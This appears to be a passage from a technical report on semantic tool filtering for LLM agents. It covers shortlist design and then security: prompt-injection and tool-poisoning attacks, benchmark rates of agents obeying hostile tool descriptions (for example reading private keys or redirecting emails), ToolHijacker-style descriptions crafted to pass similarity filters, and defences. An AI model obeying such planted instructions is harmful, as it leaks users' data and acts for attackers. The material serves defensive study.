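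The adaptive list did very well in the first test, nearly matching a list of 50 tools. With embeddings on the same catalogue, it did much worse than showing five tools for every request, because of how the reward is calculated. The correct tool ranked first for 77.5% of the test requests and in the top five for 97.5%. A list of one scores 8.53 bits when it contains the correct tool and a list of five scores 6.21, so always showing one tool averages 6.61 bits and always showing five averages 6.05. The reward is therefore higher for always showing one tool, even though this omits the correct tool in 22.5% of requests, which few operators would want.

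Adapting the length of the tool list helped most when the correct tool ranked low. On ToolBench, the adaptive list included 16.7% of the correct tools ranked 6th to 20th, while a fixed list of five included none. However, the adaptive list included only 74.4% of the correct tools ranked 2nd to 5th, and the fixed list included all of them.

Repantis and colleagues also gave the lists for 120 BFCL requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had to choose exactly one tool. When the correct tool was on the list, Claude chose it 93.1% of the time with adaptive lists, which averaged 2.2 tools, and 87.1% of the time with fixed lists of five. But the adaptive lists included the correct tool less often, so across all requests Claude chose it slightly more often with the fixed lists (73.3%) than with the adaptive ones (71.7%). The 93.1% and 87.1% figures also cover different sets of requests, because the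 adaptive lists omitted the correct tool for some of the harder ones.

The comparison is fairer for the 78 requests where the correct tool ranked first, because every list included it. Claude chose correctly 94.9% of the time from five tools, and necessarily 100% of the time from one. The four extra tools therefore caused errors in about 5% of these requests, or about 1.3% per tool. If a wrong choice carries a penalty of 100, the same as a lost tool, each extra tool adds an expected penalty of about 1.3, and the best threshold in the invented example is still 0.3. The true penalty may be lower for an agent that can decline to choose or correct its mistake.

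### Adding past requests to the score

Records of which tools handled earlier requests can improve the ranking, but they can also lower the rank of unused tools. In *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index*, Chakraborty (2026) added past requests to the search index as extra entries for the tools that had handled them. Each tool then received the score of its best-matching entry.

On StableToolBench, a catalogue of 3,180 tools, the hit rate with five results rose from 65.8% to 80.1% for requests whose tools could have a usage history. For requests that needed tools with no history, it fell from 73.3% to 40.0%. On TOUCAN, a catalogue of MCP tools, it fell from 48.6% to 20.3% for tools without a history. The loss was small on a third catalogue, ToolRet, possibly because few of its tools had any recorded use.

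A tool with ten past requests has eleven chances to match a new one, while an unused tool has only one, its description. The content of the past requests hardly mattered. Unused tools lost about as much when Chakraborty replaced those requests with text of the same length, taken mostly from other tools' past requests. Replacing them with other tools' documentation did much less harm, which may mean that a new request tends to match anything written like a request. In a live system, the effect could reinforce itself, because a new tool can't build up past requests if it is never shortlisted.

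Chakraborty's alternative scores descriptions and past requests separately, standardises both, and combines them with a weight w between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − w) × z(description) + w × z(best past request), if the tool has been used

score = z(description), if it has not

This raised the hit rate for tools that could have a history by 14.8 percentage points on StableToolBench, 16.5 on TOUCAN and 3.2 on ToolRet. For unused tools, the hit rate rose by 5.2 points on StableToolBench and did not detectably change on the other two. A used tool can still rank above an unused one if a past request matches closely, but having more entries alone no longer gives it an advantage. These tests measured only the search, so the effect on task completion is unknown.

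### When no tool passes

An empty shortlist can mean that the request needs no tool, that the catalogue has no suitable tool, or that a suitable tool scored too low. It should not trigger the fallback that LiteLLM uses when scoring fails, which passes every tool, because a message such as "thanks, that's all" needs none.

For that message, the model should answer without tools. A short reply such as "Go ahead" might score just as low, but the agent then needs the tools from the previous turn, so the software should keep the earlier shortlist for such replies. *MassTool* uses one step to predict whether a request needs a tool and another to search for the tool.

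If the request does seem to need a tool, the next step is to search more widely. In *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026), an agent can reword its query or repeat it, and repeating it returns the best matches the agent has not yet seen. When no single tool fits, the search tool in *PlanBench-XL* (2026) returns a message suggesting that the agent look for a route through intermediate steps. For example, an agent that cannot find a tool for refunding an order by email address might then look for one that uses the address to find the order number.

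If the wider search also fails, the agent should tell the user what it cannot do. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, counts this as the correct response when the available tools cannot achieve the goal. An agent fails the test if it uses a workaround or claims to have finished without mentioning the missing capability. Models need clear instructions on this, since the model in the Apple study often carried on with the wrong tools.

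When a request is unclear, asking the user a question is more useful than widening the search. "Send this to the team" could mean an email or a chat message, and a wider search would only find more ways to send it. Sadani and Kumar attribute 14 of the 29 failures in their simulation to ambiguous requests that matched several similar tools. A clarifying question would have resolved these, but they counted asking one as a failure.

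## What the filter does for security

A semantic filter can protect an agent in two ways. It can keep a hostile tool description out of the model's context, which protects against tool poisoning. It can also withhold the tools an attacker needs, so that an agent deceived by a hostile email cannot carry out the email's instructions. This protects mainly against environment injection. A filter may provide one of these protections while largely failing to provide the other.

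### Keeping a hostile description out of the context

A poisoned description does no harm until a model reads it, and then only if the model obeys. The chance that an attack succeeds on a given request is therefore:

P(success) = P(description enters the context) × P(agent obeys, once it has entered)

Suppose a company's agent handles 200 requests a day and one tool in its catalogue is poisoned. Without a filter, the model reads the poisoned tool's description 200 times a day. If the filter admits the tool for 4% of requests, the model reads it 8 times a day. The table compares an agent that obeys the description half the time with one that obeys it 5% of the time, treating each reading as an independent chance.

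| | No filter | Filter admits 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Readings per day | 200 | 8 |
| Expected successes per day, agent obeys 50% of the time | 100 | 4 |
| Expected successes per day, agent obeys 5% of the time | 10 | 0.4 |
| Chance of at least one success in a day, at 50% | almost 100% | 99.6% |
| Chance of at least one success in a day, at 5% | almost 100% | 34% |

The filter removes 96% of the expected successful attacks for both agents. This helps a lot if each success does separate damage, such as skimming one payment, but much less if one success is enough, such as stealing a private key. Even the agent that obeys only 5% of the time has an 87% chance of leaking the key within five days.

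The 4% can also understate the risk, because a poisoned description usually affects only certain requests. An instruction to redirect outgoing emails does nothing when the user asks about the weather. Suppose that 10 of the 200 daily requests involve sending an email, and that the filter admits the hostile tool for 8 of those 10 and for no other requests. The model then reads the description 96% less often, but the attacker loses only two of ten opportunities. The relevant admission rate is the one for requests the attack could affect, which here is 80%.

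### How often agents obey a poisoned description

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) tested 20 model configurations with 1,348 attacks built around 45 real MCP servers. It put each poisoned description into the context beside the server's real tools, so its results measure only the second factor in the formula. An attack succeeded if the agent used a real tool to do the harm, for example by reading a private key with a trusted file tool. The success rate averaged 36.5% and ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with reasoning turned off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%.

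These figures may slightly understate the danger, because in 18.9% of the failed attacks the agent called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues count these cases as failures because the attack was meant to work through trusted tools, but running an attacker's tool can also do harm.

A filter would probably affect the three types of attack differently. In the first, the hostile tool imitates one the user wants, such as a clock, and its description instructs the agent to read the private key before checking the time. This succeeded 36.7% of the time, and a filter would tend to admit the tool because it matches the request. In the other two types, the hostile tool has a different stated purpose. One is presented as a security check, with instructions to read the key before any file operation (26.7% success). The other instructs the agent to change a detail of another tool's call, such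 as the recipient of an email (46.7% success). A filter is more likely to exclude these tools, although the words "file operation" or "email" make their descriptions more similar to the requests the attacker is targeting.

An attacker cannot easily leave those words out. Wang and colleagues took hostile instructions that other researchers had written for tool results and moved them into tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8b in its reasoning mode, these instructions succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for attacks written as tool descriptions. Wang and colleagues attribute the low rate to the lack of a trigger, a phrase that tells the agent when to act.

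Liu, Tang and colleagues found much higher rates in a May 2026 benchmark, described in *When the Manual Lies*. They ran 32 attacks five times on each of eight models, then checked the test machine for evidence of harm, such as a new file or a log of outgoing data.

| Model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89.7% |
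| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 81.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.3% |

Six of the eight models exceeded 82%. The agents also completed the user's own request in 92% to nearly 100% of runs, depending on the model, so users would have had little reason to suspect anything.

Liu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 82.8% of the time with newly added hostile tools and 95.2% of the time with trusted tools whose descriptions an attacker had altered. A semantic filter is poorly suited to stopping the altered tools. Users need a trusted file reader, for example, and the filter will keep admitting it for requests about files. Software that screens text for malicious content had little effect. With it, the attack success rate fell to 84.4% for GPT-4o and rose slightly to 99.8% for Gemini.

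All eight of those models are now old, and newer tests show lower rates. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.5, in July 2026 in up to twelve frameworks, the programs that connect a model to its tools. Attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time in AG2, 16.6% in Pydantic AI, and between 23% and 24% in Haystack, Google ADK, Semantic Kernel and LlamaIndex. Every model received the same system prompts and tool definitions, so the chance that an attack succeeds depends on the framework as well as the model.

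*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tests two generations of models on tools that web pages offer to agents. In the five attacks that relied mainly on a misleading description, the agent called the malicious tool an average of 39% of the time with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 30% with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Results varied widely among the newer models: one attack succeeded 72% of the time against Gemini and never against Claude, while another succeeded 50% of the time against Claude and 12% against Gemini. The success rate of attacks that relied on weaknesses in the protocol hardly declined, remaining between 94% and 100% on the newer models.

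Better models are therefore less likely to obey a hostile tool, but that probability is still not near zero. The filter lowers the risk further by reducing the chance that the agent sees the tool, and the two probabilities multiply. If the filter admits the hostile tool for 10% of the requests that matter, and the agent obeys it 20% of the time, the agent would carry out the attack on 2% of those requests.

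### GatewayBench's attack results

GatewayBench comes closest to measuring both factors together. Besides ordinary tasks, it has 150 in which hostile text reaches the agent indirectly, 102 through a tool and 48 through data a tool returns. These 150 come from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a platform for testing agents under attack. In one of its examples, a user asks the agent to read recent emails containing a customer's request, and the attacker has placed an email in the same inbox.

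Zheng and colleagues found that attacks using hostile tools succeeded much less often when the gateway revealed tools on demand than when it listed them all. With GPT-5.1 in the agent program OpenClaw, tool injection succeeded 51.5% of the time when the gateway listed every tool. This fell to 40.6% as they added up to 1,500 irrelevant tools, perhaps because the hostile text became a smaller part of what the model read. With gateways that reveal tools on demand, the rate stayed near 16% throughout. The gap was narrower for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's agent software, where the rate fell from 53.9% to 45.1% with every tool listed and was about 31% with tools revealed on demand.

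The two kinds of gateway showed no comparable gap under environment injection. With GPT-5.4, they stayed within about 3 percentage points of each other. With OpenClaw, the overall results imply rates of roughly 23% and 15% before any tools were added, a difference of about four cases in 48. The ranges for individual gateways overlapped. Zheng and colleagues explain that a gateway controls which tools enter the context but not what those tools return. On-demand search may also fail to limit what the agent can do, because an agent that can look up tools during a task can find the one it needs to follow instructions in a hostile email.

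The lowest attack rates may not reflect better security, because some agents also failed at many ordinary tasks. An agent that cannot find the tools for its user's task will seldom find the ones an attacker needs. In OpenAI's agent software, GPT-5.1 obeyed about 21% of tool injections with on-demand gateways, but it also completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks. With the Enkrypt gateway, it carried out 11.3% of all indirect attacks and completed 23.3% of ordinary tasks.

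Strata is the only one of the three on-demand gateways that searches by meaning, so its results are the most relevant to semantic filtering. The table compares it with the average for the four gateways that list every tool, in tests with no irrelevant tools added. The attack figures combine tool and environment injection.

| | Every tool listed | Strata |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.1: attacks that succeeded | 42.5% | 18.7% |
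| OpenClaw, GPT-5.1: user tasks completed under attack | 63.0% | 64.0% |
| OpenAI software, GPT-5.4: attacks that succeeded | 47.2% | 33.3% |
| OpenAI software, GPT-5.4: user tasks completed under attack | 58.0% | 55.3% |

In these two settings, Strata had lower attack rates and completed about as many of the users' tasks, so the lower rates do not come from a broken agent. This is the best available evidence that semantic search reduces tool poisoning in practice. It is only indirect evidence for a filter that runs before the model, because with Strata the model writes the search query and then retrieves a tool's details before using it. Each task also ran only once.

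With GPT-5.4, tool injection succeeded about 20% of the time through the Bifrost gateway, 33% through Strata and 41% through Enkrypt. Bifrost shortens the tool descriptions it shows, and Zheng and colleagues say this often kept the hostile text from the agent. Its advantage therefore came from removing text, regardless of the tool's subject. Enkrypt's long listings may put the hostile description back into the context after the agent's first search.

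The benchmark's description does not suggest that the hostile tools were written to rank highly in a search. An attacker who wrote tools that way could raise the first factor considerably, so these rates are closer to what a filter achieves against an attacker who ignores it.

### Withholding the tools an attacker needs

The filter also limits what hostile text already in the context can make the agent do. If a web page contains instructions to email the user's files to a stranger, an agent with no email tool cannot follow them, however persuasive they are.

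*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect by combining 97 user tasks in office work, Slack, travel and banking with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. The hostile instructions were in the data that tools returned. One of the defences was a "tool filter", in which a language model reads the user's task and chooses the tools the task will need before it sees any outside data. For a request to summarise emails, the model can choose the tool that reads them and leave out the one that sends them. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 47.7% of the time with no defence and 7.5% with the filter.

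The filter works because many user tasks only require reading, while the attacks require the agent to send, pay or change something. But in 17% of cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack. If attacks succeeded at the undefended rate in those cases and never in the others, the overall rate would be 0.17 × 47.7%, or about 8%. This is close to the measured 7.5%, which suggests that most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools the agent needed for the user's task.

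In November 2026, Shavit recalculated the results from AgentDojo's published records of the old GPT-4o runs, using 76 of the tasks (*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, 2026).

| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 67.1% |
| Marking tool results as data | 40.2% | 69.7% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 25.4% | 82.9% |
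| Classifier that detects hostile text | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| Tool filter | 6.5% | 69.7% |

The classifier stopped nearly as many attacks as the tool filter but kept the agent from finishing many ordinary tasks. The tool filter did not measurably harm ordinary work. Under attack, the agent completed slightly more user tasks with the filter (56.1%) than without it (51.0%).

The filter also held up against stronger attacks. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used software that repeatedly revises hostile text to find a version that works, and counted an attacker's goal as reached if any attempt succeeded. Against GPT-4.1, these attacks reached 69.7% of goals with no defence and 17.4% with the tool filter, the lowest rate of the four defences tested. They reached 65.2% when the defence was to repeat the user's request, which had worked well against fixed attacks. With the filter, the agent's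 success rate on ordinary tasks fell only from 85.0% to 81.7%.

It is less clear how much protection current agents need. In a small live test by Shavit, hostile text reached GPT-5.2 in all 20 runs, but the agent never followed it, even with no defence, so a filter could not have improved the result. With only 20 runs, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, and the test used the same fixed attack as the 2024 benchmark. *VeriGrey* also tested GPT-5.2, using hostile "skills", which are packages of code and written guidance that users add to OpenClaw. Only one of ten original skills made the agent misbehave, but revised versions of eight did. An agent's resistance to a known attack is therefore weak evidence that it would withstand a determined attacker.

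### Why an embedding filter may do less

The AgentDojo results do not directly apply to a semantic filter, because a language model chose the tools in those tests. The model could reason that summarizing emails requires reading them but not sending any. An embedding filter relies only on the similarity between texts, so a tool that sends emails is likely to score well on any request about email.

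The length of the shortlist also matters, because a limit meant to avoid leaving out needed tools is usually too high to keep dangerous ones from the agent. AgentDojo's four sets of tools contain between 11 and 28 tools each. LiteLLM's default limit of ten would remove only one tool from the smallest set, unless the similarity threshold removed more. In Shavit's own system, where a language model also plans the task in advance, the average plan contained 4.1 tools.

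A language model used as a filter has to read the tool descriptions, so a poisoned description could instruct it to select the hostile tool for every task. Shavit's threat model rules this out by assuming that the attacker cannot change the catalogue, and AgentDojo places its hostile text only in tool results. An embedding model also processes every description, but it converts the text into numbers and doesn't follow instructions, so hostile wording can only affect the score. An embedding filter is therefore safer for untrusted descriptions, while a language model is better at working out which trusted tools a task needs.

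A developer could first use embeddings to narrow a large catalogue to perhaps 20 tools, then use a language model to choose the necessary ones. The language model would still read any hostile description that passed the first step, but it could run without access to the user's data or the ability to call tools. None of these studies tested this combination.

### Refusing calls to hidden tools

Leaving a tool out of the model's context does not by itself prevent the agent from calling it. The model produces a call as text, so it can write the name of a tool it was never shown. A hostile web page can supply the name and the required inputs, or the model can guess them. In GatewayBench, GPT-5.1 often called tools it had made up, and a guess such as send_email could easily match a real tool.

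The filter hides a tool from the model, but the tool still works if the host passes on every call it receives. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) makes this point about hiding tools in general and recommends checking each call before it reaches the tool. In an example from *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), the host keeps a closed list of permitted tools for each server, and the list for an email server contains only the search tool. If hostile text leads the model to call a tool that deletes all messages, the host blocks the call and records the attempt before anything reaches the network, even if the server had advertised that tool.

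That list doesn't change between requests. To get the second security effect from a semantic filter, the host needs a list that changes with the shortlist, as in Tool Attention. The check can be very fast because it doesn't use a language model. Shavit's version, which also examines the arguments and the order of calls, takes a median of 5.7 microseconds.

Limiting an agent's tools is harder when the model can search for them. If the tool that runs SCOUT's search results accepts any name in the catalogue, the agent can call any tool listed there. The host also has to check the name passed to that tool against the user's permissions or a list made for the task.

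OpenAI offers an option that restricts which tools the model can call but leaves the tool list unchanged, so the model still reads every description.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, connect these checks to a long-standing computer security problem called the confused deputy, in which an outsider tricks a program into using authority that it holds on someone else's behalf and the outsider lacks. For example, the author of a hostile email has no access to the user's bank account but could trick an agent that does. Surapani and colleagues argue that software should check every action at the moment of the call, because a valid login identifies the agent but doesn't show whether the user wanted a particular payment.

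### Choosing tools before reading untrusted data

If the filter chooses its tools before the agent reads any outside data, hostile text in that data cannot influence the choice. Shavit gives an example from AgentDojo in which a user asks for the names and email addresses of the other people invited to a networking event. The plan, made from the request and the catalogue alone, contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description includes an instruction to email an attacker. The agent tries to send the message, but the check blocks the call because the plan has no tool for sending email.

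A filter that runs again after each tool call could undo this protection. If it scores tools against the latest message, as WSO2's gateway does by default, a calendar entry containing "send an email to this address" would raise the score of the email tool just when the agent would need it to follow that instruction. Scoring tools against only the user's words avoids this, but misses tools that the agent turns out to need partway through the task.

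A fixed list therefore sometimes omits tools the agent needs. In Shavit's test, the plan included every necessary tool in about 85% of ordinary runs, and a strict list of permitted tools blocked 16.2% of ordinary tasks. The strict list also reduced successful attacks from 45.7% to 9.6%. These results come from replaying the old GPT-4o records and assuming that the agent gave up after a blocked call. A live agent might find another route, in which case more attacks and more ordinary tasks would succeed than these figures suggest.

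Letting the agent freely use tools that only read the user's own data recovers some of the tasks the filter would block. Shavit sorted AgentDojo's 69 distinct tools by hand into 44 of this kind, 24 that change or send something, and one that fetches web pages. Exempting the first group reduced the share of blocked tasks from 16.2% to 8.8%, while the rate of harmful actions stayed at 9.6%. The fetching tool had to stay restricted, even though it seems only to read, because an agent can put stolen data in the web address it requests. In a stricter version of the system, exempting this tool raised attack success from 2.0% to 5.8%.

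Choosing tools in advance also protects only the current task. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that a hostile message could tell the agent to wait until a later request brings the right tool. For example, a user might ask the agent to summarize an email in the morning and to send one in the afternoon. The filter correctly admits the sending tool for the second request, but the hostile text from the morning is still in the conversation. Starting a new context for each task would remove that text, along with anything useful the agent had learned.

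Withholding tools does not stop an attack that needs only the tools the agent still has. For example, a hotel's listing could persuade the agent to recommend that hotel over better ones, even if the agent used only the search tool the user wanted it to use.

### Selecting by risk and authorisation

A semantic filter treats a tool that reads a file the same way as one that deletes it if both descriptions match the request. Another kind of selection considers what a tool can do and whether the user has authorised it. The table shows how each method would probably treat five tools when a user asks the agent to summarise an email from a colleague.

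| Tool | By relevance | By risk and authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| search_emails | admitted | admitted |
| read_email | admitted | admitted |
| send_email | probably admitted | withheld |
| delete_email | probably admitted | withheld |
| get_weather | cut | admitted |

The last row shows why filtering by risk alone is not enough either. Looking up the weather is harmless, but if an attacker has poisoned the tool's description, admitting the tool exposes the model to the hostile text. The two rules reduce different dangers, because the relevance rule removes the weather tool and the risk rule removes the sending and deleting tools.

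Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, combine a risk rule with a test of whether the task needs the tool. Each tool has a risk level and a list of facts that must hold before the agent may have it. Sending an email, for example, requires a confirmed recipient. The software works out the tools needed for the next step towards the goal, and then applies this rule, where F is that set of tools:

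visible tools = { t in F : t is low-risk, or every authorisation t requires is in place }

If this leaves no tools, the software offers one that can obtain the missing authorisation, such as a tool that asks the user to confirm the recipient. If no trusted tool can do that, the software stops and asks for help.

When several routes lead to the goal, the software also prefers the safer ones. It gives each route a score and takes the lowest:

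score = total cost of the tools + λ × total risk of the tools

Low-risk tools add 0 to the total risk, medium-risk tools 1 and high-risk tools 4. The parameter λ sets how much extra work the software will do to avoid a dangerous step. At λ = 2, the agent completed every task in the researchers' benchmark. At λ = 0.5, the software sometimes chose a short route through a dangerous tool and then blocked that tool because its authorisation was missing. As a result, half of the tasks that required authorisation failed.

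The benchmark has 100 tools for email, calendars and files, and 240 trials in which data returned by a tool contains an instruction for the agent to do something dangerous. The main test used a simulated agent that follows the instruction whenever it has the tool needed to do so, so the results measure only which tools each method exposed.

| Method | Risky tools visible per step | Attacks that succeeded |
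|---|---|---|
| Every tool | 26.0 | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.7 | 100% |
| Every tool the agent has the inputs to run | 1.5 | 75% |
| Only tools needed for the next step | 0.20 | 25% |
| Needed for the next step, low-risk or authorised | 0.18 | 0% |

Keyword selection removed 90% of the risky tools but stopped none of the attacks, because it kept the tools the attackers wanted. An embedding filter would probably have the same problem, since both methods select tools that resemble the request. The 100% attack success rate is a worst case, however, because Iyer and Babu deliberately wrote tasks in which a dangerous tool looks relevant, and a real model would refuse some of the instructions that their simulated agent obeyed.

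They repeated the comparison between the last two methods with seven live models, including Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every model made the dangerous call in 25% of trials without the authorisation rule and in none with it. The identical rates are weak evidence about the models' judgement, because the software made them choose one tool at each step where it could, and 25% is the share of tasks with a dangerous shortcut. The rule increased token use by about 17%, mostly because of the extra confirmation steps.

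The method depends on the host refusing calls to hidden tools and on labels that an attacker cannot change. A tool's own description is not a reliable guide to its risk, because a hostile developer can describe a dangerous tool as harmless. Iyer and Babu had two people label every tool based on what it does, and used the higher risk level when the two disagreed. A large catalogue that changes often would need repeated labelling, whereas a semantic filter can score a new tool as soon as someone adds it.

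Authorisation also has to come from a source the attacker cannot control. When the researchers let hostile text record a recipient as confirmed, attacks succeeded 25% of the time, the same as with no authorisation rule. Even genuine authorisation covers only access to the tool. Once the agent may send an email, hostile text could still lead it to change the address or add private information to the message, and the rule does not check for either. Shavit found that also restricting arguments to values the user had specified, such as a named recipient, reduced successful attacks from 9.6% to 4.3%, but raised the share of ordinary tasks with at least one flagged call from 16.2% to 32.9%.

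## How a hostile tool passes the similarity test

An attacker who expects a semantic filter will write a tool description to pass it, and a similarity score can't distinguish that description from an honest one.

### Relevance is not trust

The filter's score depends only on the user's request and the tool's description, which the tool's publisher writes. A dishonest publisher can describe a wanted function as well as an honest one can, and can even build a tool that performs it. A high score therefore shows that the tool is described as doing what the user wants. It does not show who wrote the description, whether it is true, or what else the tool does.

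If a hostile tool's similarity score is at least as high as that of the honest tool the user needs, every threshold that admits the honest tool also admits the hostile one. An attacker can always at least match the honest tool's score by copying its description, because an embedding model gives identical texts identical embeddings. A better embedding model would not help, since both tools are relevant.

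Suppose someone adds a hostile tool called instant_refund to the shop assistant's catalogue, and it scores 0.66 for "refund order 4417 and tell the customer". This score is invented, like the others in this example.

| Tool | Invented score | Threshold 0.30 | Threshold 0.65 | Top-k (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| instant_refund (hostile) | 0.66 | admitted | admitted | admitted |
| refund_payment | 0.62 | admitted | cut | admitted |
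| refund_policy | 0.44 | admitted | cut | admitted |
| send_email | 0.41 | admitted | cut | cut |
| get_order | 0.37 | admitted | cut | cut |
| sync_notes | 0.11 | cut | cut | cut |
| weather | 0.08 | cut | cut | cut |

Raising the threshold to 0.65 makes things worse by leaving only the hostile tool on the shortlist. A threshold above 0.66 excludes it but leaves the list empty. Under top-k, the hostile tool also takes send_email's former place. Rescaling the scores for each request doesn't help either, because it keeps their order. Rejecting tools with suspiciously high scores could also remove the best honest matches, and the attacker could aim for 0.62 to avoid rejection.

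The attacker's one real difficulty is that hostile instructions must share the description with an account of the tool's function, and text on another subject can lower the similarity score. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured this with documents instead of tools in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*. They placed hostile text in 11 standard document collections and searched them with ordinary questions. Text that contained only the attacker's instructions never came up, because legitimate documents always matched the questions better. When they added a short passage fitted to a particular question, the same text reached the top five results nearly every time with eight embedding models, some of them proprietary. As few as ten tokens were enough, and preparing them cost as little as $0.21 per question with OpenAI's models.

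### ToolHijacker

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, tested an attack called ToolHijacker. They added one hostile tool to a catalogue, then sent requests for the task it was meant to capture. The MetaTool catalogue had 199 legitimate tools and ToolBench had 9,650. They chose seven tasks per catalogue and wrote 100 versions of the request for each task. For each request, the filter selected the five closest tools.

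The attacker in this test had no access to the catalogue, the search model, the agent's model, the length of the shortlist or the users' wording, and prepared the hostile tool's description using substitutes for them. On MetaTool, where each task already had four or five suitable tools, the hostile tool still reached the shortlist for all 700 requests with both versions of the attack. On ToolBench, it reached the shortlist for 95.1% of requests with one version and 97.3% with the other.

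A shorter list gave little protection. On one MetaTool task examined more closely, one version of the attack ranked the hostile tool first for 89% of requests, so a one-tool shortlist would usually have contained only the hostile tool. The researchers tested only top-k, but a tool that ranks first also passes any similarity threshold that at least one tool passes.

They also split the hostile description into a part that describes the function and a part meant to influence the agent's choice. The table shows the results for the same task, with GPT-4o as the agent.

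| Text in the hostile description | Reached the shortlist | Agent chose the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 100% | 99% |
| Account of the function only | 100% | 5% |
| Part aimed at the agent's choice only | 65% | 63% |

A plain description of the tool's function was enough to pass the filter every time. The attacker needed the second part only to make the agent prefer the hostile tool to legitimate ones, and that is also the part a reviewer might notice.

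Attackers who ignore the filter do much worse. Five kinds of hand-written hostile description got GPT-4o to choose the attacker's tool for 0.4% to 32% of requests, compared with 84% to 96% for ToolHijacker. Shi, Yuan and colleagues say the rates were low because the search seldom found these descriptions. A semantic filter therefore stops some attacks, mainly those not designed to get past it.

### Results on newer models

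All eight language models in the ToolHijacker tests date from 2024 or earlier. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) repeated the attack on GPT-5, a 2025 model. GPT-5 chose the hostile tool 80.9% of the time on one set of tasks and 88.7% on another. Their own attack, TSA, uses descriptions that read more naturally. On the same two sets, it succeeded 92.1% and 90.1% of the time against GPT-5, and 75.2% of the time on both against Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model.

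These agents received their tools directly, with no search step, so the rates measure only the agent's choice. The filter would probably not have changed the rates much, because TSA keeps the hostile tool's description close in meaning to that of the legitimate tool it imitates, and texts with similar meanings get similar scores.

The age of the embedding model could affect whether a hostile tool reaches the shortlist. The age of the agent's own model doesn't, because the search runs before that model is used. The only OpenAI embedding model in the ToolHijacker tests was text-embedding-ada-002, from 2022. In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) used the newer text-embedding-3-small, which LiteLLM pairs with its default threshold. They took 100 popular skills from ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw, and added a short passage to each, about 1% of the length of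 an average skill file. They then ranked each modified skill against the 20 leading skills in its category. The modified skills reached the top three in 56% of cases, compared with about 15% expected for an average skill.

### Predictable requests and open catalogues

An attacker who wants to capture refund requests does not need to know how a particular customer will word theirs. In the ToolHijacker test, the hostile tool reached the shortlist every time, whether the attacker had prepared with one sample request or ten.

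But the operator can also predict the requests that an attacker can predict. A shop could assign one approved tool each to refunds, payments and outgoing email, and use the search only for rarer requests. A high score on refund requests would then not get a hostile refund tool selected. This takes manual work for each task, so it suits a few sensitive functions better than a catalogue of thousands.

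Anyone can publish a tool in an open catalogue, including an attacker. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) worked from a census of 24,135 MCP servers, and ClawHub alone listed about 64,000 skills in May 2026. An attacker can also add many tools at once and push legitimate ones off the filter's shortlist, as *ToolFlood* (2026) describes. A closed catalogue contains only tools the operator has approved, so strangers cannot add their own.

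An operator who needs an open catalogue could at least look for copied tool descriptions. Afsar compared the descriptions from a random sample of 400 servers and found no near-duplicates by different authors, so a new tool whose description closely matches another publisher's would be unusual enough to review. But the sample was small and would seldom have contained both an original and its copy. An attacker could also avoid the check by describing the same function in other words.

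### Transfer between embedding models

Attackers rarely know which embedding model a filter uses, so their text has to work on models they didn't design it for. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues tested this in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), using eight search models and three sets of questions. Their hostile documents were unreadable strings of word fragments that software had fitted to one model. They added 50 of them to collections of millions of documents and counted how often at least one reached the top 20 results.

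Against the model they were made for, the results ranged from 0% for GTE to 99.5% for the older Contriever. Against any other model, the rate was below 1%. This seems to suggest an operator could stay safe by keeping the choice of embedding model secret.

Readable text transfers far better between search models. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports that hostile documents fitted to one search model reached the top ten results of five others for 64.7% of questions on average. *VerTox* (2026) reports that readable documents fitted to the weakest model in its test also worked against stronger ones, including a commercial embedding model. The table lists the main results, but the studies used different collections and list lengths.

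| Study | Hostile text | Success on models it was not made for |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | unreadable strings | top 20 for under 1% of questions |
| *SilentRetrieval* | readable documents | top 10 for 64.7% of questions on average |
| Shi, Yuan and colleagues, ToolHijacker | readable tool descriptions | top 5 for every request, one task, four models |

Changing the embedding model stops attacks that use unreadable strings but not those that use readable text, probably because the strings exploit the quirks of one model, while readable text relies on what embedding models have in common. Developers train all of these models to place texts of similar meaning close together, so a clear description of a refund tool will score well for refund requests with any competent model. Li and colleagues warn that they did not test attackers who first build an imitation of the target model, which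 could make unreadable strings more effective.

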